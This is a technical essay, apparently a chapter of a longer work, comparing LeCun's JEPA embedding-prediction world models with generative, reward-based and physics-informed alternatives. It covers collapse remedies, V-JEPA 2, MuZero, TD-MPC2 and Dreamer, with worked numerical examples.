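Yann LeCun considers generating the future the wrong task for a world model, however well the model does it. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution*, he argued that world models should be "action-conditioned predictors in abstract representation space", meaning that they should predict embeddings. One slide lists things they should not be, including world simulators, digital twins and video generation systems.

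The argument dates from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper in which LeCun (2022) proposed JEPAs. Roughly, the argument is that a camera records many details that nobody can predict, and a model that must reproduce the recording has to use capacity on these details even though decisions rarely depend on them. A world model should therefore be free to leave them out, and training should compare its prediction with the real future in a representation that need not contain them.

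### What cannot be predicted

LeCun's examples of unpredictable details are the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. The carpet is the weakest example because a model can copy the texture from an earlier frame that shows it. Leaves and ripples are better examples because differences in the wind too small for a camera to pick up soon change how they look.

LeCun says that nobody can predict such details accurately over long periods, or without enormous resources. A driver who knows how they will steer and use the pedals can predict the car's path for the next few seconds, but the exact path over a whole trip also depends on traffic lights and other cars. The driver can still estimate when the car will arrive. Some long-term predictions are possible only if they leave out detail, so LeCun wants to stack JEPAs in levels, with higher levels predicting further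 ahead using coarser descriptions.

### A ball among random pixels

A hypothetical video with two parts can show how unpredictable detail affects training. The first part is a patch of 1,000 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random in every frame. The second is a row of 64 pixels in which a ball appears as one bright pixel.

A common way to score a forecast is by its loss in bits, which is $-\log_2 p$ if the model gave probability $p$ to what actually happened. Each random pixel adds 1 bit, so the patch adds 1,000 bits per frame whatever the model learns. A model that gives equal probability to each of the ball's 64 possible cells adds another $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, while one that predicts the correct cell with certainty adds none. Learning to predict the ball perfectly therefore lowers the loss from 1,006 to 1,000 bits, or by 0.6 per cent.

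The 1,000 bits add the same constant to every model's loss. Training depends on differences in the loss, so this constant does little harm by itself, though it does make the training signal noisier. In this idealised case, a model scored on pixels also needs almost no capacity for the noise, because its best forecast for the patch is a 50 per cent chance of white for every pixel.

In real training, a model that sees the same recordings many times can lower its training loss by memorising the noise, by up to 1,000 bits per frame compared with 6 for the ball. Leaves cause a different problem because, unlike random pixels, they are partly predictable. A larger model can keep improving its score by simulating wind and branches more finely. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between the leaves and the ball, and the leaves cover more pixels.

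The effect is clearest in a tokenizer, because the code has to store the noise itself and not just the probabilities. Suppose the code has room for 500 bits and training minimises squared error, with black as 0 and white as 1. For a random pixel that the code omits, the decoder's best output is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. Using six bits to store six random pixels therefore removes an error of 1.5. Using them to store the ball's cell removes only 0.98, since without them the decoder can output a brightness of 1/64 for every cell, so the best code stores noise and omits the ball. If each cell were two pixels in size, storing the ball's cell would remove more error than storing the noise. Perceptual losses such as LPIPS change these weights, but storing one detail still leaves less room for others. This is probably the strongest part of LeCun's case, and it concerns the code more than the forecasting.

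Now suppose that the ball is equally likely to move one cell to the left or to the right. Three kinds of model handle the next frame differently:

| Model | Random patch | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel predictor trained on squared error | Uniform grey, squared error 250 | Two half-bright balls |
| Sampler, such as a flow-matching model | A new random pattern, squared error about 500 | One ball, on the left in half of the runs |
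| Embedding predictor trained on squared error | Can leave it out | A point halfway between two embeddings |

The grey patch and the double ball are blurred averages. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) gives such averages as a reason why predicting images had worked less well than predicting text. As with the tipping cup, averaging gives the lowest squared error. The double ball has an error of 0.5, while a forecast that picks one side has an average error of 1.

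A sampler avoids the blur, but its squared error on the patch is twice as high because two independent random patterns disagree on about half of their pixels. The Brown lecture still illustrates the blurriness of pixel prediction with two papers from 2016, and its next slide mentions diffusion as a way to choose among several futures. Dawid and LeCun also objected that nobody can represent a properly normalised probability distribution over all possible frames. A flow-matching model avoids this problem by drawing frames from the distribution without calculating their probabilities.

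LeCun nevertheless maintains, in the lecture and in earlier slides (LeCun, 2025), that generative prediction does not work for images and video. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by training inside a generative model of the game. When Meta introduced an early JEPA for images, it likewise blamed the generative target for the extra fingers that image generators used to draw, but later generators mostly learned to draw hands with the same kind of target. NinjaLABO's *JEPA* (2026), notes on a talk that LeCun gave in Zurich in June, gives a more defensible version of the claim, that training should be judged by whether it produces a useful representation rather than by whether the video looks clean.

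Unpredictable detail can also interfere with planning. Suppose a planner compares generated frames with a goal picture, pixel by pixel. The random patch contributes about 500 to the squared distance, give or take 16, while a ball in the wrong cell contributes 2. With a sampler, the planner would need roughly 500 frames per plan to tell fairly reliably which of two plans puts the ball in the right place. The blurry predictor would do better, because its grey patch adds the same 250 to every plan's score. An embedding that contains only the ball's cell removes the problem, but so does a separate scoring model that detects only the ball. This is therefore an argument against measuring distance in pixels more than against generating them.

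### What decisions depend on

Predicting embeddings handles the random patch well, but it isn't enough to handle the ball. *VJEPA* (2026) shows that minimising the squared error between embeddings amounts to fitting a bell curve of fixed width, which has only one peak. If the embedding is the ball's position, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the middle cell, where the ball never goes. With the sum of absolute differences, which V-JEPA 2 uses, the middle cell is no worse than either side. Forecasts in an embedding space can therefore still be blurred averages, but the blur is no longer visible.

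The encoder could also discard the ball's direction, which is as unpredictable as the noise, but this would ruin the model even as it lowered the loss. LeCun's argument works best where unpredictable details are also irrelevant, and often they are important. For example, whether the car ahead will brake is hard to predict, but it matters a great deal to a driver.

LeCun's solution is to give the predictor $F$ an extra input $u$, which supplies whatever the present does not determine:

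$$\mathcal{E}(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) = \min_u \, \lVert F(z_t, a_t, u) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

For a car approaching a fork, $u = 0$ might mean the left branch and $u = 1$ the right. During training, the loss uses the value of $u$ that fits best, and during planning the model can try several values. Like the latent actions in the first Genie, $u$ has to be small, or it could encode the entire embedding the model is supposed to predict. Neither V-JEPA 2's robot version nor LeWorldModel has such an input, so each predicts a single embedding.

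Dawid and LeCun write that decisions usually need only the relevant details, which depend on the task. They are surely right, but developers often train a world model before they know the task. Ripples on a pond don't matter to a robot walking past, but they may matter to one looking for fish. The case for leaving out details seems stronger for the industrial data that LeCun also has in mind. An Airbus A380 has about 25,000 sensors, and an engineer who wants to know whether an engine will overheat doesn't need an accurate forecast of every reading.

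### How a JEPA learns

For the recordings of cups, one training step of a simple JEPA would go like this:

1. The encoder $E_\theta$ turns the current picture into an embedding, $z_t = E_\theta(o_t)$.
2. The predictor $F_\phi$ combines this embedding with the recorded action and outputs a forecast, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = F_\phi(z_t, a_t)$.
3. The encoder also embeds the picture that the camera actually took next, $z_{t+1} = E_\theta(o_{t+1})$.
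4. The computer measures the distance between the forecast and the real embedding, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce it.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \big\lVert F_\phi(E_\theta(o_t), a_t) - E_\theta(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

A pixel predictor's target is a fixed recording, but here the encoder affects both the prediction and the target, so training changes both. If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers $c$ for every picture, and the predictor also outputs $c$, the loss is $\lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0$. This is the lowest possible loss, but the model is useless for planning because every plan ends at distance zero from every goal.

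A model can also lower its loss through less extreme shortcuts. Dividing all the embeddings by 10 cuts the loss by a factor of 100 without teaching the model anything. The embeddings can also shrink into a few dimensions and lose most of their information. LeCun's 2022 paper acknowledges that a JEPA, unlike an ordinary predictor of pictures, needs an additional mechanism to keep the embeddings of different pictures apart.

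### Three remedies for collapse

V-JEPA 2 uses two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of one copy in the usual way. The other copy, which produces the targets, follows slowly:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow m\,\bar{\theta} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ slightly below 1. The computer also stops the gradients at the target, meaning that it treats the target as a list of fixed numbers when it works out how to change the weights. An update can then move the forecast towards the target, but not the target towards the forecast.

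This works well in practice, but a constant embedding would still give zero loss, and the method only makes training unlikely to reach one. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that such training does not, in general, minimise any well-defined quantity. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual safeguards against collapse to a game of "Whac-A-Mole" in *LeJEPA*.

A second remedy, VICReg, penalises collapse directly. It looks at a batch of pictures and adds two terms to the loss:

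$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} \max(0,\, 1-\sigma_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

Here $D$ is the length of the embedding, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its $j$-th number across the batch, and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between the $i$-th and $j$-th numbers. A constant embedding has $\sigma_j = 0$ everywhere and gets the full variance penalty. Without the covariance term, the encoder could satisfy the variance term by storing the same fact $D$ times. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so some nonlinear duplication can remain. The method also takes a lot of tuning in world models. PLDM, which adds further terms for changes over time, has six weights to set, and Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations on the Push-T task.

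The penalties also limit the encoder's freedom to leave out noise. Suppose the embedding has one number to spare after recording everything predictable. If the encoder fills it with a random pixel, scaled to standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction error rises by $\sigma^2$ and a variance penalty of weight $\mu$ falls from $\mu$ to $\mu(1-\sigma)$. For $\mu \le 2$, the total is lowest at $\sigma = \mu/2$, so the encoder always stores some noise. The loss still favours predictable information, which satisfies the penalty without adding prediction error, whereas the 500-bit tokenizer favoured noise. LeCun's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which a JEPA stores noise last but may still store some.

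LeJEPA and LeWorldModel use the third remedy, SIGReg, which asks for more than spread. It pushes the embeddings of a batch towards a standard normal distribution with the same width in every direction. Checking this directly is difficult with hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg checks one-dimensional shadows. It picks random directions $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(M)}$ of length 1 and projects each embedding onto them, $h_n^{(m)} = z_n \cdot v^{(m)}$. For each direction, it compares the resulting numbers with a bell curve:

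$$T^{(m)} = \int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n^{(m)}} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T^{(m)}$$

The average over the $N$ embeddings is their characteristic function, which completely determines a distribution. The characteristic function of the normal distribution is $e^{-t^2/2}$. The weight $w(t)$ makes extreme values of $t$ count less. If all embeddings are equal, the average has absolute value 1 at every $t$, but the normal curve is only 0.135 at $t = 2$, so the penalty is large. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a distribution is normal if its projection onto every direction is normal.

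Balestriero and LeCun choose this shape because the later tasks are unknown. Suppose someone fits a linear rule to embeddings with two numbers, whose variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ add up to 2. The uncertainty of the fitted rule is proportional to $1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2$, which is 2 if the variances are equal and about 10.5 if they are 1.9 and 0.1. Balestriero and LeCun also derive the normal shape for two kinds of nonlinear rule and tested the method on more than 60 network designs.

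LeWorldModel applies it to planning. The model has 15 million weights and turns each frame into 192 numbers. For Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained it on 20,000 expert recordings, cut into pieces of four frames with five actions between consecutive frames. They used 1,024 directions and $\lambda = 0.1$, with no slow copy and no stopped gradients. Only $\lambda$ needed tuning, and training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. The model planned well on several simulated tasks but did worse than its rivals on the simplest, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that data with so little variety can't easily fill a 192-dimensional bell curve.

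Other researchers dispute the theory behind SIGReg. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) argues that no fixed shape for the embedding distribution is the natural choice when the structure of the later tasks is unknown, because treating all directions alike is already an assumption. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) derives a correlated shape for data that combine several senses. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (November 2026) finds that the SIGReg penalty can be small even when the embeddings are far from the intended distribution. The penalty may therefore work for reasons other than the one in the theorem, which would weaken the case for this exact shape but not the practical result that training with the penalty avoids collapse.

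### V-JEPA 2 and its robot version

*V-JEPA 2*, from Meta (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), is the largest test of the approach described so far. The team first trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. Most of the footage came from YouTube. The team kept scenes that resembled those in a few standard collections of human activities, and this selection improved the results in a comparison.

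The first stage involves no actions. The computer cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in size, and removes many of them. The encoder processes the remaining blocks, $x$. The predictor receives their embeddings along with markers $\Delta$ for the positions of the gaps, and it has to supply the missing embeddings. The slow copy of the encoder provides the answers from the complete clip $y$:

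$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \big\rVert_1$$

where "sg" marks the stopped gradient and the loss counts only the missing blocks. If a gap hides part of a rolling ball, the rest of the clip often reveals where the ball must be. It doesn't reveal the position of every blade of grass behind it, and the encoder can learn to drop such details from the target. This stage teaches the model to fill gaps in what happened, which is not yet a forecast of what an action would do.

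For the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million weights, called V-JEPA 2-AC. The data were just under 62 hours of video in which people steered a robot arm by remote control, including failed attempts. Each training clip lasts four seconds and contains 16 frames. An action is a list of seven numbers that describe how the gripper moved, turned, and opened or closed. The predictor also receives the arm's current pose. The loss has two parts:

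$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \lVert \hat{z}_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat{z}_3^{\text{roll}} - z_3 \rVert_1$$

In the first part, the predictor always works from the embeddings of real frames. In the second part, it predicts two steps in a row, using its first prediction to make the next, which prepares it for rollouts. Because the encoder is frozen, this stage can't cause collapse. It also can't recover anything the encoder has dropped, a limitation it shares with Dreamer 4's frozen tokenizer.

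The resulting model let robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories pick up and place objects, so 62 hours of robot data were enough to connect actions to what the encoder had learned from the internet. One weakness of the training set, as with Cosmos 3, is that it records the movements the gripper made rather than the commands it received. Predicting embeddings also does not correct for what the operators knew but the camera did not record. A JEPA trained on the records of the operator who knew which cups were full would learn the same misleading 10 per cent as a video model.

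The word "abstract" can also mislead, because an abstract embedding can contain more numbers than the frame it represents. V-JEPA 2-AC represents each frame as a 16 by 16 grid of embeddings with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 in total. The frame itself, at 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, has 196,608. The embedding need not preserve every detail, but it is far larger than LeWorldModel's, which has 192 numbers.

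### AMI Labs

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to pursue this programme at his own company. The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia, which makes the generative Cosmos models.

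In *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), AMI Labs says it plans to build world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. In his Brown lecture, given under the company's name, LeCun adds the goal of planning at several levels of detail and asks whether stacked JEPAs could model human cells and organs. Most of the working systems in the lecture come from outside the company, though members of the AMI team helped develop some of them. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's, and LeWorldModel lists universities and a Samsung laboratory as affiliations. These systems are evidence for the approach, but they don't show what the company has achieved. In September, TechCrunch published a report headlined *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*.

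### What decides which features the embedding keeps

Training a model to predict what is predictable does not determine what it will learn. Suppose that every recording of the robot and the cup comes from a different room with a different carpet. An encoder could represent only the carpet, and the predictor would be right every time by copying the embedding, because the carpet stays the same throughout a clip. With enough different carpets, the embeddings could vary enough across the batch to satisfy VICReg or SIGReg. The loss would be almost perfect even though the embeddings contained no information about the cup.

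Maes and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Early in training, pictures decoded from LeWorldModel's embeddings mostly showed features that change slowly, and the moving parts appeared later. PLDM has a term that requires the embedding to vary within each clip, so it can't encode only the carpet. An optional term requires a network to infer the action from two successive embeddings, so the embeddings must contain whatever the action changed.

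The loss also doesn't determine the scale of the features. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if an embedding has zero prediction error, any invertible linear change of it also has zero error, given a matching change to the predictor. Multiplying or dividing the number for the cup's position by 100 would lose no information, but a planner that measures distance to a goal would give the cup far more or far less weight. SIGReg largely fixes this, because only rotations and reflections preserve its bell curve, and they leave distances unchanged. It still doesn't determine which facts the embedding contains.

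*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), which Meta released in March 2026, provides good evidence that such choices matter. It found that V-JEPA 2's embeddings contained little accessible information about where things are in a picture. The loss had counted only the missing blocks, so the encoder could use the visible ones to gather information about the whole clip. When the team made the visible blocks count as well, overlap with the correct outlines in a simple object-outlining test rose from 22.2 to 33.8 per cent, but accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8 to 62.5 per cent. Applying the loss to several layers of the encoder brought that accuracy back to 72.1 per cent. These results changed with which predictions the loss counted and where in the network it was applied, although what was predictable in the videos stayed the same.

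The encoder's training data matter too. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to read the gripper's rotation from the embeddings of two models. The correlation with the true angle was 0.92 for DINO-WM, whose encoder had learned from about 124 million images, and 0.21 for LeWorldModel. Both models predict embeddings, but only DINO-WM's would give a planner the angle it needs to turn the gripper.

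LeCun concedes in his 2022 paper that the designs of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what counts as predictable. To steer the embedding, he suggests also training it to predict quantities known to matter for a class of tasks, which for the cup might be its position and tilt. Advocates can add that pixels are not a neutral target either, because squared error weights each object by its size and brightness. This is why the tokenizer encoded six random pixels rather than the ball. A JEPA lets designers replace those weights with deliberate choices about what to hide, how far ahead to predict and which actions to include.

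The drawback is that mistakes in those choices are harder to notice. A tokenizer's loss rises a little if it discards the gripper's angle, but a JEPA's loss may even fall if its encoder does the same. Engineers will then discover the mistake only when they test the embedding for the angle or when the robot fails to grasp the cup.

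## Views in between: predicting reward, combining both targets, building in known laws

Designers can base a latent's contents on what the task requires. The gripper's angle, for example, is worth keeping because a robot that misjudges it will drop the cup. Designers can also train a model to predict both pictures and latents, or build known physics into it so that it has less to learn.

### Keeping only what affects reward

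Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the reward criterion an exact form. Let $v(s)$ be a guess at how much reward the robot will collect from state $s$ onwards. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ updates the guess by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

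The policy picks the action $a$, and the environment supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A learned model has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. It is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Take an environment with only two states, curtain open and curtain closed. The robot earns 1 for each push and nothing for waiting. The real curtain changes state in 30 per cent of steps, but in the learned model it never moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that always pushes collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ from either state, and looking one step ahead gives

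$$\text{environment: } 1 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10) = 10, \qquad \text{model: } 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$$

The model is value equivalent for this policy and its value function, although it is wrong about the curtain, the only thing that moves. If the task changes so that a push earns 1 only while the curtain is open, always pushing is worth about 5.8 from the open state and 4.2 from the closed one, but the model gives 10 and 0. It makes these errors because the original task didn't require it to learn how the curtain behaves.

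Adding policies and functions to the two sets leaves fewer acceptable models, until only a perfect one remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many models then remain even if the set contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. Features that don't affect any of these values can behave in any way in these models.

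The best argument for this approach is that models have limited capacity. The 2020 paper proves that a limited model trained to match the environment's transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent solution it could have represented. Similarly, the tokenizer used its 500 bits on random pixels and had none left to encode the ball.

### MuZero

The best-known model of this kind is MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It consists of three functions:

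$$z^0 = E(o_{1:t}), \qquad (\hat{r}^k, z^k) = F(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\hat{p}^k, \hat{v}^k) = f(z^k)$$

The encoder $E$ turns the past frames into a latent. Given that latent and an action, the predictor $F$ outputs the next latent and the immediate reward. From each latent, $f$ estimates which moves are promising, $\hat{p}$, and how much reward will follow, $\hat{v}$. Training rolls the model out for five steps along recorded play and adds up the errors in the predicted rewards, $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{v}$. No term in the loss compares the predicted latent $z^k$ with the real frame or its latent.

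To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations, 800 per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. The search favours moves with high estimated value or high $\hat{p}$, and the final weights it gives to moves become the training target for $\hat{p}$. MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though AlphaZero had the rules of each game built in and MuZero had to learn their effects. MuZero also beat the best earlier system, R2D2, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

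In Go, the learned model worked as well as the true rules even in searches of ten seconds, a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 continuations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained dozens of MuZero agents on two simple control games and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards that the models predicted for various policies with the true ones. The errors grew as a policy departed from the one that had collected the data, so a model that doesn't predict images still needs training data that covers the policies it evaluates. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because $\hat{p}$ steers it towards moves for which the model is more accurate, but this also limits how much planning can improve on the current policy.

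Chance events can also make MuZero mispredict reward. Its rollout receives the later actions but none of the frames in between. In the forest example of Rezende and colleagues, the recorded hugs mostly followed the sight of a teddy bear, so a model that doesn't see those frames would overestimate the reward for hugging. Go doesn't have this problem because each move has only one possible result. A 2022 extension, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), adds a separate step for chance events between the action and the next state. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found the more general problem that MuZero's loss, as normally used, does not always recover the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

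### TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combine reward prediction with embedding prediction. For each step of a recorded sequence, the loss is

$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - \text{sg}(E(o_{t+1})) \rVert^2 + \text{CE}(\hat{r}_t, r_t) + \text{CE}(\hat{q}_t, q_t)$$

with less weight on later steps. The first part is the usual JEPA loss with a stopped gradient. The other two use cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted distribution fits its target, to penalise mistakes about the reward $r_t$ and about $q_t$, an estimate of all reward to come.

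The parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. Embedding prediction provides a training signal in the many steps without reward, while the other parts push the encoder to represent the cup and not just the carpet. The other parts also discourage collapse, because a constant embedding can't distinguish good situations from bad ones. They would no longer do so if the data contained no reward at all.

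TD-MPC2 plans with MPC in the embedding space, and some of the candidate plans come from a learned policy. Hansen and colleagues used the same settings for 104 simulated control tasks, and they trained one agent with 317 million weights to control different bodies across 80 tasks.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot-control paper from September, still builds on this design, and *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) compares it with EZ-M, an agent with only 16 million weights that learns many humanoid tasks at once. Learning many tasks might help because, under value equivalence, each task adds policies and value functions that the model has to get right, which leaves it less freedom to be wrong about the environment. For example, the curtain would matter if even one task in twenty depended on it.

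The main drawback of training purely on reward is that every recording must include rewards. Internet video has none, so a model trained this way can't learn from the million hours of footage that V-JEPA 2 used.

### Rebuilding the picture but planning without it

PlaNet, from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, also plans by predicting rewards from latents, but it learns these latents partly by reconstructing images. Its recurrent state-space model splits the latent into a memory $m_t$, which follows a fixed rule, and a random part $z_t$:

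$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid m_t)$$

With only the memory, the model could not represent a cup that may tip either way. With only the random part, it would have trouble remembering anything for many steps. When a new frame arrives, an encoder replaces the forecast $p(z_t \mid m_t)$ with a better-informed distribution, $q(z_t \mid m_t, o_t)$. The loss per frame is

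$$-\ln p(o_t \mid m_t, z_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid m_t, z_t) \;+\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid m_t, o_t)\,\big\Vert\,p(z_t \mid m_t)\,\big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed frame, and the second penalises errors in the predicted reward. The KL divergence measures how much information the frame added to the latent beyond what the forecast contained, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The model therefore has both a reconstruction loss and a latent prediction loss. During planning, it predicts rewards without generating frames. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent, which kept this model but replaced the search with a policy trained on imagined rollouts.

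The combined loss can avoid the mistake of the 500-bit tokenizer. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reconstruction term is half the squared error. Storing a random pixel adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of surprise per frame and reduces the reconstruction term by only 0.125, so the loss is lower if the model leaves the pixel out. Storing a ball that moves predictably reduces the reconstruction term by 0.49 per frame and adds no surprise once the model has located the ball. But if the ball steps left or right at random, storing it adds 0.69 nats per frame, which is more than the 0.49 reduction. The loss is then lower if the model stops tracking the ball, however much depends on it, unless the reward term makes up the difference.

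DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, softens the penalty by ignoring the KL term while it is below one nat per frame and by reducing the encoder's share to a tenth. The first change means the ball's random step incurs no penalty. With the second, however, storing an extra random pixel adds 0.07 to the loss but removes 0.125, so the model again benefits from storing noise. The paper describes the same dilemma in practice, where three-dimensional scenes with much irrelevant detail need a strong penalty and games in which a single pixel can matter need a weak one. Its compromise worked with fixed settings on more than 150 tasks, so the balance seems less delicate than the toy example suggests.

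A designer could also add a decoder's loss to an ordinary JEPA, giving $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$. The decoder prevents complete collapse, but the model can still reduce the squared error between embeddings by shrinking them. For example, the encoder can store a random pixel at a hundredth of its normal scale, which cuts the prediction error by a factor of 10,000, and the decoder can multiply it back. Such a model needs something to keep the scale fixed, such as SIGReg. The KL term doesn't have this problem because rescaling a latent doesn't change its information content.

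*Dream to Control* compared training signals on simulated control tasks. Reconstruction did best on most of them. A contrastive loss, which rewards latents for matching their own frame better than other frames, solved about half, and predicting reward alone was not sufficient. MuZero's success doesn't contradict this, since it trained on 20 billion Atari frames, while Dreamer had 5 million steps per task. According to *Dream to Control*, predicting reward should be enough with a large and varied dataset. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the next version of Dreamer, preventing reward from shaping the latent improved the score in 15 games, lowered it in 22 and made no difference in 18.

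Newer experiments suggest that the latent needs a rich training signal, which doesn't have to come from pixels. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) removes the decoder and predicts embeddings instead. In the survival game Crafter it scored 16.2 per cent, against 14.5 for DreamerV3, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score fell to 3.2 without embedding prediction, but only to 12.7 when reward could no longer shape the latent. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces reconstruction with a loss that reduces redundancy among the latent's dimensions, much as VICReg's covariance term does. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports gains on memory and navigation tasks and performance similar to strong rivals on control tasks.

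### Generating embeddings instead of pictures

Most of the embedding predictors described so far output a single embedding, so when two outcomes are possible, they predict a point halfway between them. Flow matching can solve this if it generates embeddings instead of codes. A frozen vision encoder such as DINOv2 supplies the target embeddings, and the network learns to turn noise into one of them. Each run then produces one definite future, with the cup tipped left or right, and a separately trained decoder can render it for an engineer to see. The method can represent several futures and also use what the encoder has already learned about objects.

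Such embeddings are hard to generate, partly because they contain so many numbers. V-JEPA 2-AC's embedding of a frame contains 163,840 more numbers than the frame. Since the encoder computes each embedding from a frame, the embeddings of all possible frames form a surface with at most as many dimensions as a frame has numbers. From any point on this surface, at least 163,840 independent directions lead to lists of numbers that no frame produces. A small error in one of these directions may make a predictor or decoder work poorly if it has only received real embeddings. Designers can train a tokenizer to produce short codes that tolerate small errors, but a ready-made vision encoder wasn't trained to do this.

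The usual flow-matching target, $z - n$, makes this worse because it contains noise in every direction. Each cell of V-JEPA 2-AC's grid has 1,408 numbers. If the network computes them in its last layer from only 1,000 internal numbers, its output can vary in at most 1,000 directions, and a squared error of at least 408 per cell remains after any amount of training. Predicting the clean embedding avoids this, since simple arithmetic then recovers the direction:

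$$z - n = \frac{z - z^{(\tau)}}{1 - \tau}$$

Dreamer 4 predicts clean codes for a similar reason.

Repetition within the embedding also means that the outcome is settled earlier in noise removal. Suppose that 100 numbers all record which way the cup tips. Halfway through the process, their average is +0.5 or −0.5 with noise of only 0.05, so the direction is no longer in doubt. If only one number recorded it, the odds at that point could still be 3.3 to 1. The repeated numbers effectively settle the direction in the first tenth or so of the process. A few evenly spaced steps would skip over that period, so the designer has to put more steps near pure noise.

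Even a perfect generator of embeddings can't restore information that the encoder dropped, such as a gripper angle, and it also has to generate any irrelevant detail that the encoder kept.

### Building in what is already known

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, warn that a model trained only on data can come to ignore friction if this lowers its prediction error. The alternative is to supply the laws and learn only the unknown quantities. If a cup leaves the gripper at speed $v$, it slides a distance of

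$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ describes the friction between cup and table. Suppose a cup released at 0.5 metres per second slides 6.4 centimetres. Then $\mu$ is about 0.2, and at twice the speed the cup should slide about 25 centimetres. One push is enough for a forecast well outside the recorded range, and this is the strongest argument for building in physics. PIN-WM, one of the systems in Chen and Zhu's survey, applies the idea to rigid bodies in general. Its equations of motion are part of the network, so training can adjust the physical quantities directly.

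The formula also holds no matter who chose the push. In the case of the operator who knew which cups were full, a good simulator would calculate separately that full cups slide and empty ones tip. It would still need the share of full cups, and an engineer who estimated that share from the hard pushes alone would get the misleading 10 per cent again.

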